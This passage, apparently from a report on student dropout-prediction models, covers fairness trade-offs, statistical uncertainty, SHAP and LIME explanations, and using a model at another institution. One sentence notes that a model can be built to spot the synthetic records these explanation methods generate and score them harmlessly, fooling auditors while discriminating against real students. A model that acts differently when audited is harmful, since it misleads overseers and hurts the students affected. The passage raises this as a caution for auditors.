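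Suppose the college prefers equal precision and finds another model. This model also misses 25 per cent of non-completers in each group, but 70 per cent of the students it flags in each group are non-completers. It would flag about 129 students in group A and 171 in group B, again filling the 300 places. Its false-alarm rate would be 8 per cent in group A and 21 per cent in group B.

Equal flag rates would do more damage. The college would give 180 places to group A and 120 to group B, which is 30 per cent of each. Even with a perfect model, 40 of group B's non-completers would not get a place, and 60 places would go to group A students who did not need them.

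Chouldechova derived the general relationship between precision and the two error rates. With b for the base rate, it is

false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − missed-student rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same missed-student rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, shows a similar conflict between measures. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS answered that its high-risk labels were right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

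Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anybody sets a threshold. They wanted scores that are calibrated within each group, and that have the same average in both groups among people who have the predicted outcome and also among people who do not. The argument is short. Let x be the average score of a group's non-completers and y the average score of its completers. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals its base rate b, so

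b·x + (1 − b)·y = b

which rearranges to

y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b)

If a model's scores are calibrated in both groups, and the average scores of non-completers and of completers are each the same across groups, then the groups must have the same non-completion rate, unless the model is perfect and scores every non-completer 100 per cent and every completer 0. At the invented college, the ratio of non-completers to completers is 0.25 in group A and 0.67 in group B. If non-completers in both groups score 70 per cent on average, completers have to average 7.5 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

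Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result holds however the scores are produced, so a college can't avoid it by having advisers estimate the risks instead.

### When the theorems do not matter much

The conflict is small when the base rates are close. With base rates of 27 and 29 per cent, the error rates in the table above would give a precision of 69 per cent in one group and 71 in the other, a difference too small for an adviser to notice. The conflict also shrinks as models become more accurate. With base rates of 20 and 40 per cent, a model that missed 5 per cent of non-completers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of completers would have a precision of 92 per cent in the first group and 97 in the second, but student models are far less accurate than that.

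A college may not need every measure to be equal. If the help is a friendly phone call, a higher false-alarm rate in group B means more of its members get a call they did not need. The college can accept that and equalise the missed-student rate and precision.

The theorems also do not rule out equal AUCs. In *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on the records of 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. Students from under-represented minorities dropped out at a higher rate (18.9 per cent) than other students, but the model's AUC after the first year was about the same for both groups.

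The size of the conflict also depends on how the college defines completion. If the invented college stopped counting transfers as failures, precision at the same error rates would fall from 60 to 44 per cent in group A and from 80 to 76 per cent in group B, widening the gap from 20 to 32 percentage points.

### Which group does the model disadvantage?

In research on real students, findings about fairness often depend on the measure. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) used a US survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. The task was to predict which of those who went to a four-year institution would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The dataset has 15,244 students and 27 inputs. Across four common methods and 30 random splits of the data, 77 per cent of predictions were right on average. Predicted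 success counts as positive in the paper, so its false positives are missed students in the table below, and its false negatives are false alarms. The table's figures are for a random forest.

| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-student rate | 73% | 65% | 28% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 12% | 21% | 19% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the model is biased against Black and Hispanic students because it more often predicts failure for those who succeed. That is clearly right if the model is used for admissions. But a college that used it to offer tutoring would overlook two in three White students who were going to leave without a degree, and only one in three such Black students. *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association, reports the researchers'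 view that the consequences depend on how the model is used, and that biased predictions may bring disadvantaged students more support. Even then, false alarms could do harm by leading advisers to steer these students towards easier subjects.

Error rates can also make a model look better for a disadvantaged group than it is. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, fitted two logistic regressions to the records of Virginia's community colleges, without using race as an input. They trained one on 4.4 million course enrolments to predict whether a student would get at least a C in a course, and tested it on 754,000 later enrolments. The other predicted whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years, and they tested it on 62,618 students.

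In the test data, White students passed 79.8 per cent of their courses and Black students 69.4 per cent. The course model flagged 52 per cent of the White students who went on to fail. The share was about 15 per cent higher for Black students, and flags on them were also correct more often. By these measures, the model directs more help to Black students. But at almost every level of predicted success, Black students passed less often than White students, so the model understated their risk. Near the cut-off, some White students would have got help ahead of Black students who were more likely to fail.

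To measure the size of this effect, Bird and colleagues simulated flagging the students with the lowest predicted chances of success. They swapped the safest flagged White student for the riskiest unflagged Black student, and repeated this until the flagged students in both groups passed at the same rate. When the bottom tenth were flagged, the swaps increased the number of flagged Black students by 23 per cent and removed 14 per cent of the flagged White students. In the degree model, the effect was nearly four times as large for the bottom tenth as for the bottom half, so a model's fairness can depend on how many support places a college has.

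These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the swaps continue until precision is equal, and even perfectly calibrated scores can have unequal precision. Comparing students with similar scores gives better evidence, and it shows that the course model is clearly miscalibrated. For the degree model, the gap at the bottom is real but small. In the lowest 30 per cent, 4.1 per cent of White students and 3.4 per cent of Black students got a degree.

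The bias seems to come partly from limited student records. It was more than twice as large among first-time students, who had no history at the colleges, as among returning students. Better information about new students might therefore help more than a statistical correction. Bird and colleagues also gave the models information on race, but this reduced the bias in only one of the two, so it is not a reliable remedy.

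### What happens when a college equalises one measure

Researchers have developed methods to change the training data, the training process or the finished scores so that a model meets a fairness measure. In an early study of this kind, *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee and Kizilcec (2020) changed the score thresholds. They used 5,443 records from a US research university to build a random forest that predicted whether students would get the median grade or better in one of six required courses, and tested it on the most recent semester. At first, any student with a predicted chance of success below 50 per cent would have been flagged in an early warning system. They then lowered this threshold to 46 per cent for under-represented minority students and raised it to 59 per cent for others, so that students who would succeed had the same chance of being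 correctly identified in both groups.

Lee and Kizilcec reported their results in terms of predicted success. The table presents them in terms of flags, with the missed-student rates and the precision of flags calculated from their published figures.

| | Minority students, before | Others, before | Minority students, after | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53% | 25% | 44% | 36% |
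| False-alarm rate | 35% | 15% | 24% | 24% |
| Missed-student rate | 25% | 53% | 29% | 35% |
| Precision of flags | 63% | 58% | 70% | 54% |

The adjustment equalised the false-alarm rates. Accuracy rose from 70 to 74 per cent for minority students and hardly changed for other students. But the adjusted model also flagged a smaller share of minority students and missed more of those who needed help, so it was slightly worse if the college's aim was to find struggling minority students. If a flag leads to help, students from the other groups benefited most, because the share of those needing help whom the model missed fell from 53 to 35 per cent.

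Lee and Kizilcec chose and tested the thresholds on the same semester's data, so the two false-alarm rates would probably match less closely in the next semester. The identity above allows any two of their three measures to hold at once, although they state that no two can. They also note that separate thresholds may themselves be unfair, because the college then holds students from different groups to different standards.

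Gándara and colleagues tried four methods that act earlier. Giving extra weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups had little effect. Altering the inputs so that their distributions overlapped across groups helped Black students in particular. Building a fairness requirement into the training worked best, though it did not remove the gaps. These methods mostly lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, but one of them, which corrects the model with a second model, raised it by 10 to 17 points. This is surprising for a fairness correction, and somebody should replicate it before a college relies on it.

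Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, reached a similar conclusion about how much fairness corrections reduce accuracy. They used data on 25,690 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, and compared groups by gender, age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.83 and a boosted-tree model 0.84. The logistic regression identified 70 per cent of the students who failed or withdrew, and 71 per cent of those it flagged did fail or withdraw. Opoku and colleagues applied four corrections to the logistic regression. Reweighting the training data and altering the inputs narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Adjusting the scores afterwards lowered accuracy and widened the gaps for age, disability and deprivation.

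The study by Opoku and colleagues is useful evidence that some fairness corrections reduce accuracy only slightly, but it does not show that they help a college find struggling students in time. Opoku and colleagues aim to identify at-risk students equally well in every group, yet their main measure compares the shares of passing students whom the model correctly predicts to pass. Making those shares equal gives every group the same false-alarm rate, but the model can still miss a larger share of at-risk students in one group than in another. Their inputs also include each student's total clicks and average score, which a college does not have in the third week of term.

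### Small groups, combined groups and missing records

Most colleges have far fewer students than Virginia's whole community college system, so their fairness figures are much less certain. At the invented college, the model missed 30 of 120 non-completers in group A, a rate of 25 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 33 per cent. The table shows the same missed-student rate for both groups, but the true rates could differ by up to about ten points in either direction. If a group had only 20 non-completers and the model missed 5, the interval would run from 11 to 47 per cent.

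Another problem with ABROCA is that it ignores the direction of a gap, so random variation can only push it up. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated models that worked equally well for two groups, with an AUC of 0.8 in each. The median ABROCA was still 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. A college that finds an ABROCA of 0.05 in a test on 300 students therefore has very little evidence about whether its model is biased.

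A follow-up, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025), presents a test that takes chance into account. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the students many times, recalculates the ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the original. If that rarely happens, the gap is probably real. In the simulations, a test on 1,000 students, 500 in each group, had the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if the AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. That is a large difference, half the distance between a mediocre model with an AUC of 0.7 and one with 0.9. A difference of 0.05 was likely to go unnoticed even with 2,000 students. If one group made up 90 per cent of the students, or 90 per cent had the same outcome, the test was weak at every sample size up to 2,000.

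Finding no significant difference between groups in one year's intake does not show that a college's model is fair. Pooling several years of students helps, as does publishing the confidence interval with the rate.

Comparing groups on a single attribute can conceal larger gaps. Suppose 200 students will not complete, 50 in each combination of gender and origin:

| Missed students, of 50 | Women | Men |
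|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 5 | 20 |
| International | 20 | 5 |

The missed-student rate is 25 per cent for women, men, domestic students and international students alike. Yet the model misses 40 per cent of domestic men and international women, and only 10 per cent of domestic women and international men. Gándara and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they merged White and Asian students into one group, and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into another. The merged figures hid that the models treated Black students less favourably than Hispanic students. The corrections they tried also worked on merged groups, which partly explains why gaps remained between the smaller groups.

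Checking combinations of characteristics can reveal hidden gaps, but it makes the problem of small groups worse because each combination contains fewer students. Borchers and Baker note that combined groups in education research usually contain hundreds of students. A college can reasonably check a few combinations that its staff have reason to worry about, and say when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

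A college may not have recorded every student's group, as happened with first-generation status in Ontario. Partial records can be worse than none if flagged students are more likely to have their group recorded. Suppose the invented college learns who belongs to group B mainly from a form that students fill in at their first advising appointment. It might then know this for 100 of the 120 non-completers it flagged, but for only 10 of the 40 it missed. The missed-student rate would appear to be 9 per cent, when it is really 25. Asking every student at enrolment avoids this. Researchers sometimes guess the group instead. Gardner and colleagues inferred gender from first names and left out everyone whose name was ambiguous, which is tolerable in a study of millions of people but a poor basis for judging a college's own model.

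### Choosing the measure

The best place to start is what a flag leads to. A college that has already decided on the help, the number of places and the relative cost of errors has answered most of the question:

| What a flag leads to | What to keep equal | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary call or email, with enough capacity for everybody above the threshold | Missed-student rate | False-alarm rate, flag rate |
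| Advising or tutoring, with too few places | Calibration near the cut-off, then missed-student rate | Precision, flag rate |
| A compulsory course, or anything else that costs the student | False-alarm rate | Precision, flag rate |
| Help that is expensive to waste, such as a home visit | Precision | False-alarm rate, flag rate |
| Help that everybody can use, where the outcome records are unreliable | Flag rate | Error rates, which the college can't measure properly |

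AUC gaps and ABROCA are useful before the college has set a threshold, or for finding that the inputs are less informative about one group than another. Once the college has a list with a fixed number of places, it should measure fairness between groups on that list.

The college should also decide how large a gap it will tolerate before it sees the results, because once it has bought the model it will probably accept almost any gap. If the uncertainty intervals are wider than the tolerance, the college needs more years of data to tell whether the gap is acceptable. If it has already been helping flagged students, it should use results from before the help began or from students who were not selected in a lottery for help, since the help affects later results.

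The invented college offers voluntary advising and has too few places, so it begins with calibration. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, and equalising error rates requires flagging group A students with a predicted risk of non-completion above 35 per cent and group B students above 45 per cent. A single cut-off would move places from group A students at around 35 per cent to group B students just under 45 per cent. Ten such moves would find one more non-completer on average, because 4.5 of the ten new students would not complete, compared with 3.5 of the ten they replaced. The moves would also raise group A's missed-student rate by about three points and lower group B's by about three.

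The college is choosing between finding one extra student for every ten places moved and giving both groups equal chances of being found. Either choice is defensible. A single cut-off treats students with the same risk in the same way and avoids the legal questions about separate standards. If the college moves twenty places and the gap reaches twelve points, it may prefer to spend money on better information about group A or on more places. It should record its choice, the gap it accepted and the reason, and repeat the check each year and before using the model anywhere else.

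## Giving advisers an explanation they can rely on

Once a college has settled its threshold and fairness checks, it can give advisers a list of students. Advisers then want to know why each student is on it, as do students, auditors and the model's developers. An explanation that suits one of these groups may be useless to another.

An adviser has perhaps twenty minutes with a student and needs to know what to ask about. A short list of the inputs that raised the model's score is enough if the adviser can recognise and check them.

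In *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Cohausz (2022) argues that colleges should generally not tell students their exact prediction, because a poor one can discourage them and a good one can make them careless. Cohausz also suggests that instructors should probably not be told who is likely to fail, in case they put less effort into those students. Cohausz would rather give students a next step and the reason for it, such as taking a related course first because it teaches material they will need.

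An auditor wants to know how the model treats whole groups, which a list of one student's inputs can't show. A developer wants to catch mistakes. For example, if the strongest input is the date of a student's last login, and the college exported its data after the dropouts had left, the model has only learned to recognise students who have already left.

### Explanations that come with the model

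An interpretable model can be explained without a second method. Suppose a logistic regression has a weight of 0.4 for each missed assignment, the average student has missed one, and this student has missed four. Missed assignments then contribute 0.4 × (4 − 1) = 1.2, which multiplies the odds of not succeeding by about 3.3 compared with the average student. Adding the contributions of all the inputs to the average student's total gives exactly this student's z, the number that the regression converts into a risk score. An adviser could check the sum with a calculator. With a small decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the score.

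Few advisers will read a list of 46 contributions, and those who do can be misled when inputs overlap. For example, site visits and page clicks rise and fall together, so a regression can give visits a large positive weight and clicks a large negative one. The total is still right, but an adviser may conclude that visiting the site more often raises a student's risk. Merging such inputs before training usually fixes this.

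### How SHAP divides up a score

A college that uses a boosted-tree model or a neural network needs a post hoc explanation of its predictions. SHAP takes the difference between the model's score for a student and the average score, and uses a rule from game theory to divide that difference among the inputs.

In a simplified example, a student at the invented college has a risk score of 60 per cent, and the model has only two inputs, missed assignments and part-time enrolment. SHAP works out what the model would predict from only part of the student's record. The model can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other students, runs the model on each version and averages the scores.

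| What SHAP keeps from the student's record | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| Missed assignments | 44% |
| Part-time enrolment | 32% |
| Both | 60% |

SHAP then adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. If missed assignments come first, they raise the score from 28 to 44, and part-time enrolment adds the remaining 16 points. If part-time enrolment comes first, it adds 4 points and missed assignments add 28. Averaging the two orders gives missed assignments 22 points and part-time enrolment 10. Together they account for the full 32-point rise from 28 to 60.

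For any number of inputs k, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average score when SHAP keeps only those inputs. With 46 inputs there are about 70 trillion sets, so most versions of SHAP use a sample. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, fits a weighted linear regression to the sample. It gives the most weight to sets with almost all the inputs or almost none, because these are the most informative about a single input.

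The credits always add up, but they are easy to misread. In the example, the two inputs raise the score by 16 and 4 points separately and by 32 together, so 12 points come from the combination. SHAP splits these 12 points equally, crediting the student's assignment record with 22 points and part-time enrolment with 10. An adviser would not guess from these credits that part-time enrolment adds only 4 points for a student with an ordinary assignment record, or that this student's score would fall by 28 points, to 32 per cent, if their assignments were ordinary.

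### How LIME imitates a model

LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the student's record and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, g the simple one, π the closeness of each copy to the student, L the mismatch between the two models' predictions, and Ω a penalty for complexity. By default, the explanation contains at most ten inputs.

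LIME's explanation of a student's score depends on which altered copies of the student's record count as close. Suppose a model scores students at 20 per cent if they have missed up to two assignments and at 50 per cent if they have missed more. For a student who has missed five, copies with four to six missed assignments all score 50 per cent, so LIME would give missed assignments no weight. If the copies ranged from zero to ten missed assignments, LIME would give missed assignments a large weight. Both explanations are right in their way, because missed assignments put the student in the high-risk group, but handing in one of them would not change the score.

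LIME and SHAP also run the model on records of students who could not exist, such as one who never logged in but submitted nine quizzes online. Someone could deceive an auditor by building a model that recognises such records and scores them harmlessly while discriminating against real students. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research in which this worked against both methods. An auditor should therefore rely on error rates and calibration for real students.

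### Four tests of an explanation

**Faithfulness** is how well the explanation matches what the model does. To measure it, an analyst sets the explanation's five top-ranked inputs to typical values, reruns the model and records how far the score moves. If the explanation is faithful, doing the same to five random inputs should move the score much less. For LIME, the analyst can also check how closely the simple model's predictions match the original's on the altered copies.

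Artificial data allows a stricter test, because the researcher knows which inputs matter. Cohausz generated 10,000 students with 26 yes-or-no inputs, eight of which had no effect on dropping out, and trained a neural network that was 99.5 per cent accurate. Across the 318 students in the test data who were predicted to drop out, LIME gave weight to one of the eight irrelevant inputs for at least one student, and SHAP gave weight to seven. Both methods also handled combinations of inputs poorly. Two inputs lowered the risk separately but raised it sharply when a third was present, and both methods listed all three as raising it. That is accurate for students with all three, but an adviser who applied it generally would be wrong about everybody else.

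**Stability** is whether the same student gets the same explanation twice. To measure it, the analyst reruns the explanation method with a new random seed, then retrains the model and runs the method again, and calculates how much each input's importance varies. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses repeated runs to measure the noise in LIME before testing whether anything else, such as recording a number in bands, changes the explanation. A college should do the same, because if a rerun reorders one student's top five inputs, a difference between two students' lists may mean nothing.

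**Agreement** is how closely the explanations from different methods match for the same student. Jaccard similarity divides the number of inputs that appear in both top-ten lists by the number that appear in either, so two lists with four inputs in common score 4/16, or 0.25. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because similar methods, such as two versions of SHAP, will agree whether or not they are accurate.

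How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. Most studies ask people to rate explanations, which shows whether people like them. A more informative test is to include some wrong explanations and see whether people notice.

### Five methods on the same students

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), Vinitra Swamy's doctoral thesis at EPFL in Lausanne, applies several of these tests to student models. For each of five EPFL online courses, Swamy and colleagues trained a neural network to predict who would pass, using weekly records of how students watched videos and did quizzes. They explained the predictions for 100 students from each course, half of whom had passed. The sample was small because some explanation methods took half an hour per student.

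They used LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two methods, CEM and DiCE, based on counterfactuals, which are versions of a student's record with something changed. CEM looks for what must stay absent from the record for the prediction to hold, and DiCE looks for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

In a signal processing course, the five explanation methods' lists of the top five inputs contained 13 different inputs in total. Full agreement would have given 5 and complete disagreement 25. LIME put nearly all the weight on a few inputs from the second half of the course, while CEM also gave weight to the first week. The two versions of SHAP gave nearly the same results, and DiCE's were fairly close to them. Across all five courses, the choice of method affected the explanations much more than the course did.

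Disagreement between the methods does not show which is right, so Swamy and colleagues tried to check the explanations against the signal processing curriculum. Week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, so an explanation of week 5 results should give weight to work in those weeks. LIME, SHAP and CEM all partly detected this for week 4. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, LIME missed the link and SHAP and CEM found only traces of it. The test relies on the network having learned these links, which nobody could confirm. Swamy and colleagues also compared the five methods on networks trained on the whole course, so an adviser in week 3 would be working with a different, weaker model.

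The team also retrained the same network five times, changing only its random starting weights. The five versions were equally accurate, but the importance of video time in week 10, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 in one version and 0.34 in another. A college that retrains its model every summer could therefore give the same student a different reason for the same score. Adding deliberately misleading records to the training data made CEM's explanations steadier in several courses, but did not reliably do the same for LIME or SHAP.

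A college is likely to lose its advisers' trust if the reasons given for its predictions change. In one study, 15 learning scientists saw cases in which two teaching assistants disagreed about a student and cases in which two models did. The assistants and the models gave the same kinds of reasons. As the disagreements grew, trust in the models fell, while trust in the assistants held steady.

### Twenty-one teachers and a false explanation

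To find out which explanations teachers trust, Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university teachers of science and technology subjects, most of them professors or lecturers. The first five interviews were pilots, so the results cover the other 21. Each teacher imagined running a course and saw three unlabelled explanations of what separated passing from failing students. One came from LIME, one came from SHAP, and the third was deliberately wrong, presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. Ten teachers judged explanations for two versions of a programming course, and the other eleven judged explanations for courses in numerical analysis and geomatics.

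| Explanation trusted most | SHAP | LIME | The false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, taught partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

People chose the false explanation in 12 of the 42 choices, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Only three of the 21 people preferred the same method for both of their courses. The thesis suggests that people chose whichever explanation best fitted what they already believed about the course.

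All but three of the teachers could still use the results to suggest an improvement to a course, such as spreading quizzes more evenly. The thesis presents this as a sign that explanations are useful, but it is weak evidence because a false explanation can also prompt sensible-sounding ideas. The interviews were also about course design, and an adviser who knows the student may be better at spotting a wrong reason. A college can easily test whether its advisers spot wrong reasons by slipping a few false explanations into a training session.

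### Networks that choose their inputs first

These results led Swamy and colleagues to build models that produce their own explanations. One of them, MultiModN, reads a student's data one block at a time and gives a prediction after each, so staff can see how much each block changed the prediction.

The InterpretCC model uses two networks. The first takes all the inputs and selects a few for each student, and the second makes the prediction from only those. A variant selects whole groups of inputs, such as those about effort or regular study. In early predictions for four online courses, the basic version selected about a tenth of the 45 inputs for each student. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of passing and failing students it classified correctly, was clearly higher than an ordinary neural network's in two courses and similar in the other two. In the signal processing course,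 it was 91 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the ordinary network.

The list of selected inputs is accurate, since the second network receives no others, but it does not show how that network combines them or why the first network chose them. For example, a student's inactivity in week two could determine which inputs are selected without appearing on the list. The researchers deliberately left the first network opaque because they think users mainly want to know which inputs counted. That may be true of advisers, but an auditor also needs to know how the inputs were chosen and combined.

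Fifty-six teachers rated explanations from four models of this general type. InterpretCC's basic version averaged 3.8 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 for two older designs. The study did not include a plain logistic regression, which a college should try first.

### An important input may not be a cause

Advisers want to change what happens to the student, but even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Cohausz distinguishes explaining a model from using it to interpret the world, with the example of a student called Bob.

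Bob plans to take a difficult course alongside three others. All three would add to his workload, but two teach related material that would help him. The model's only information about the courses is which ones students took together, and past students who took any of the three alongside the difficult course dropped it more often. LIME or SHAP would therefore probably list all three as raising Bob's risk. A counterfactual method might show that giving up one of the related courses is enough to reverse the prediction. But the best advice is to give up the unrelated course, which adds work without helping, and only someone who knows what the courses teach could work that out.

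Cohausz therefore treats explanations as a source of hypotheses. The analyst takes the inputs that LIME or SHAP identified as important, draws a diagram of how they might affect each other and the outcome, and tests the diagram with a regression. In a compulsory computer science course at the University of Mannheim, this showed that students who planned to take the exam on the later of two dates were more likely to drop out. Cohausz recommends encouraging students to choose the earlier date. This could help, but students may choose the later date because they are already behind, and an earlier exam could then hurt them. A regression on past records can't rule this out, but an experiment could.

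Many of the strongest inputs in student models are symptoms of trouble or fixed facts. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) lists failed courses, grade trends and slow progress through credits among the inputs that consistently predict best. A SHAP summary in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* shows that the strongest inputs at Massey University included the student's programme, recent failures and withdrawals, and course load. Telling a student that their risk is high because they failed two courses gives them no new information.

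Treating an input as a cause can also do harm. An adviser who reads that part-time enrolment added ten points to a student's risk score might urge the student to go full-time. If the student studies part-time because of a job, they could lose the income that keeps them enrolled.

Careful wording makes advisers less likely to mistake a predictor for a cause. The screen can accurately state that "students with this record have often left", but "at risk because of part-time study" would be a guess. It can also separate facts to check, such as a missing grade, from subjects to raise with the student, such as working hours. It can leave out age, which an adviser can't change, as long as auditors and developers see the full list of factors. Advisers will still learn most causes by talking to the student, as they seem to have done at Georgia State.

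### Perceived fairness

Colleges also offer explanations hoping that students will accept the system as fair. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment with 1,047 students in Germany. Each student saw one of four decision trees for predicting dropout. The tree had either two levels of questions or up to five, and a caption gave its accuracy as either 65 or 95 per cent.

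Students who saw the simpler tree found the reasons slightly clearer and the prediction slightly fairer (standardised effects of 0.16 and 0.12). Accuracy made no detectable difference to either judgment (0.03 and −0.01), even though students rated the 95 per cent trees as more accurate. Lünich and Keller point out that the respondents had nothing at stake. A wrongly flagged student might care more about accuracy.

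Students who felt they understood the tree also rated it as much fairer. This link was far stronger than the effect of simplicity, but the experiment did not vary understanding directly. The questions about understanding and fairness also overlapped, since agreeing that "the explanations help me understand the criteria" is close to agreeing that the reasons are understandable. Some evidence suggested that understanding mattered less to students who trusted their university.

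The accuracy result is worrying for colleges. Students judged a decision tree that is wrong about one student in three to be as fair as one that is wrong about one in twenty, so their approval is no evidence that a model treats them well. Their approval also doesn't show that simple models have smaller gaps between groups, so colleges have to measure those gaps.

### Explanations written by language models

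Language models can turn a chart of SHAP or LIME values into a paragraph, and readers like the result. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), people rated a dashboard's performance much higher (0.96 standard deviations) when a language model had written its explanations than when a teacher had, but their ratings of how well they understood the system hardly differed. The sample was small and homogeneous, and the researchers admit that the teacher's explanations were imperfect.

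Swamy and colleagues built a similar system, iLLuMinaTE, which instructs a language model to select and phrase the reasons according to theories of how people explain things. They asked 114 university students to imagine the explanations were about their own performance. The students preferred an iLLuMinaTE version to the original chart and text 89.5 per cent of the time. But each choice offered three iLLuMinaTE versions and one original, so random choices would have favoured iLLuMinaTE 75 per cent of the time. The students' ratings are clearer evidence. On usefulness, for example, one iLLuMinaTE version averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the originals.

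The thesis also reports simulated improvements in students' performance of 13.5 to 20.7 per cent, depending on the underlying method. Each participant chose an action, such as attempting more problems, and the researchers raised the matching inputs in student records and used a model to predict the results. The simulation assumes that the inputs cause success, the mistake Cohausz warns about.

A fluent paragraph can also contain reasons that are not in the model. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) limits this by tying the text to a list of contributions. In its example, taking advanced mathematics raises a school student's predicted chance of enrolling at a four-year college by 21.5 percentage points. The list starts from the average effect, 22.89 points, and adds or subtracts the contribution of each of the student's characteristics:

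22.89 − 4.63 − 4.09 + 3.82 + 3.06 − 1.56 + 2.01 = 21.50

Every number in the written explanation comes from this list, and the interpretive phrases come from a short set derived from the fitted model. A college could use software to reject any text that departs from these sources. Because the explanation describes the estimated benefit of a specific step, it supports a recommendation better than an explanation of risk would, provided the estimate is sound.

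There is little evidence on whether any kind of explanation helps students to pass. According to Swamy's thesis, Hur and colleagues (2022) designed interventions from post hoc explanations and found limited learning gains compared with expert feedback. The invented college could run a trial in which advisers see the reasons for a random half of its 300 flagged students and only the flag for the rest. It could then compare how many courses each half fails that term. Advisers might apply what they learn from the reasons to students in the other half, which would make the effect of showing reasons look smaller than it is.

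## Testing the model at another institution

A college that adopts a model from another institution can't assume that its accuracy, error rates for each group or explanations will stay the same. Suppose the invented college, where 28 per cent of students do not complete, lends its model to a neighbouring college, where the figure is 14 per cent. The neighbour needs to know whether the model still ranks students well, whether about half of the students with a score of 50 per cent still do not complete, and whether a missed assignment is still a good reason to call a student.

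### What can change between institutions

The mix of students can differ between institutions. If the neighbouring institution has fewer part-time students, but they face the same risk as part-time students at the invented college, each student's score is still right and only the average score is lower. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The base rate can also change by itself. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, study label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but people with a given outcome have the same characteristics as before. Their example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Under label shift, non-completers at the neighbour would have the same sorts of records as those at the invented college, but they would make up a smaller share of students.

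The same input can mean different things at different institutions. Students at the two German universities that Schwerter and colleagues studied used the same online practice system. At the first university, exercises earned bonus points towards the exam grade. At the second, students needed a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and the instructor reported that many stopped submitting once they had enough. The log looks the same when a student stops in week ten, but the student may be giving up at the first university and may simply have qualified for the exam at the second.

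Lastly, the link between an input and the outcome can change even when the input means the same thing. In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a random forest on 5,712 US students in the 2015 PISA survey, an international test of school students, to identify the top tenth in science. Its balanced accuracy was 71.6 per cent in the US. Across 65 countries it averaged 60.2 per cent, ranging from 74 per cent in Sweden to 50 per cent in Indonesia, which is no better than guessing. Models trained on each country's own students did well everywhere, so students in poorer countries were not harder to predict. Enjoyment of science was a strong predictor in the US but mattered less in less developed countries, where whether students ate dinner mattered more.

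Li and colleagues were trying to find top students in that study, but they got the same pattern for the bottom tenth. They filled gaps in every country's data with US medians, as a college without local data might have to, and this may account for some of the loss.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Label shift is the easiest of these changes to fix, because a college can correct the scores without retraining the model. In odds, a risk score is the product of two numbers:

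odds of not completing = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the student's record is among non-completers than among completers. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so the college only has to replace the base-rate odds:

odds at target = odds at source × (target base-rate odds ÷ source base-rate odds)

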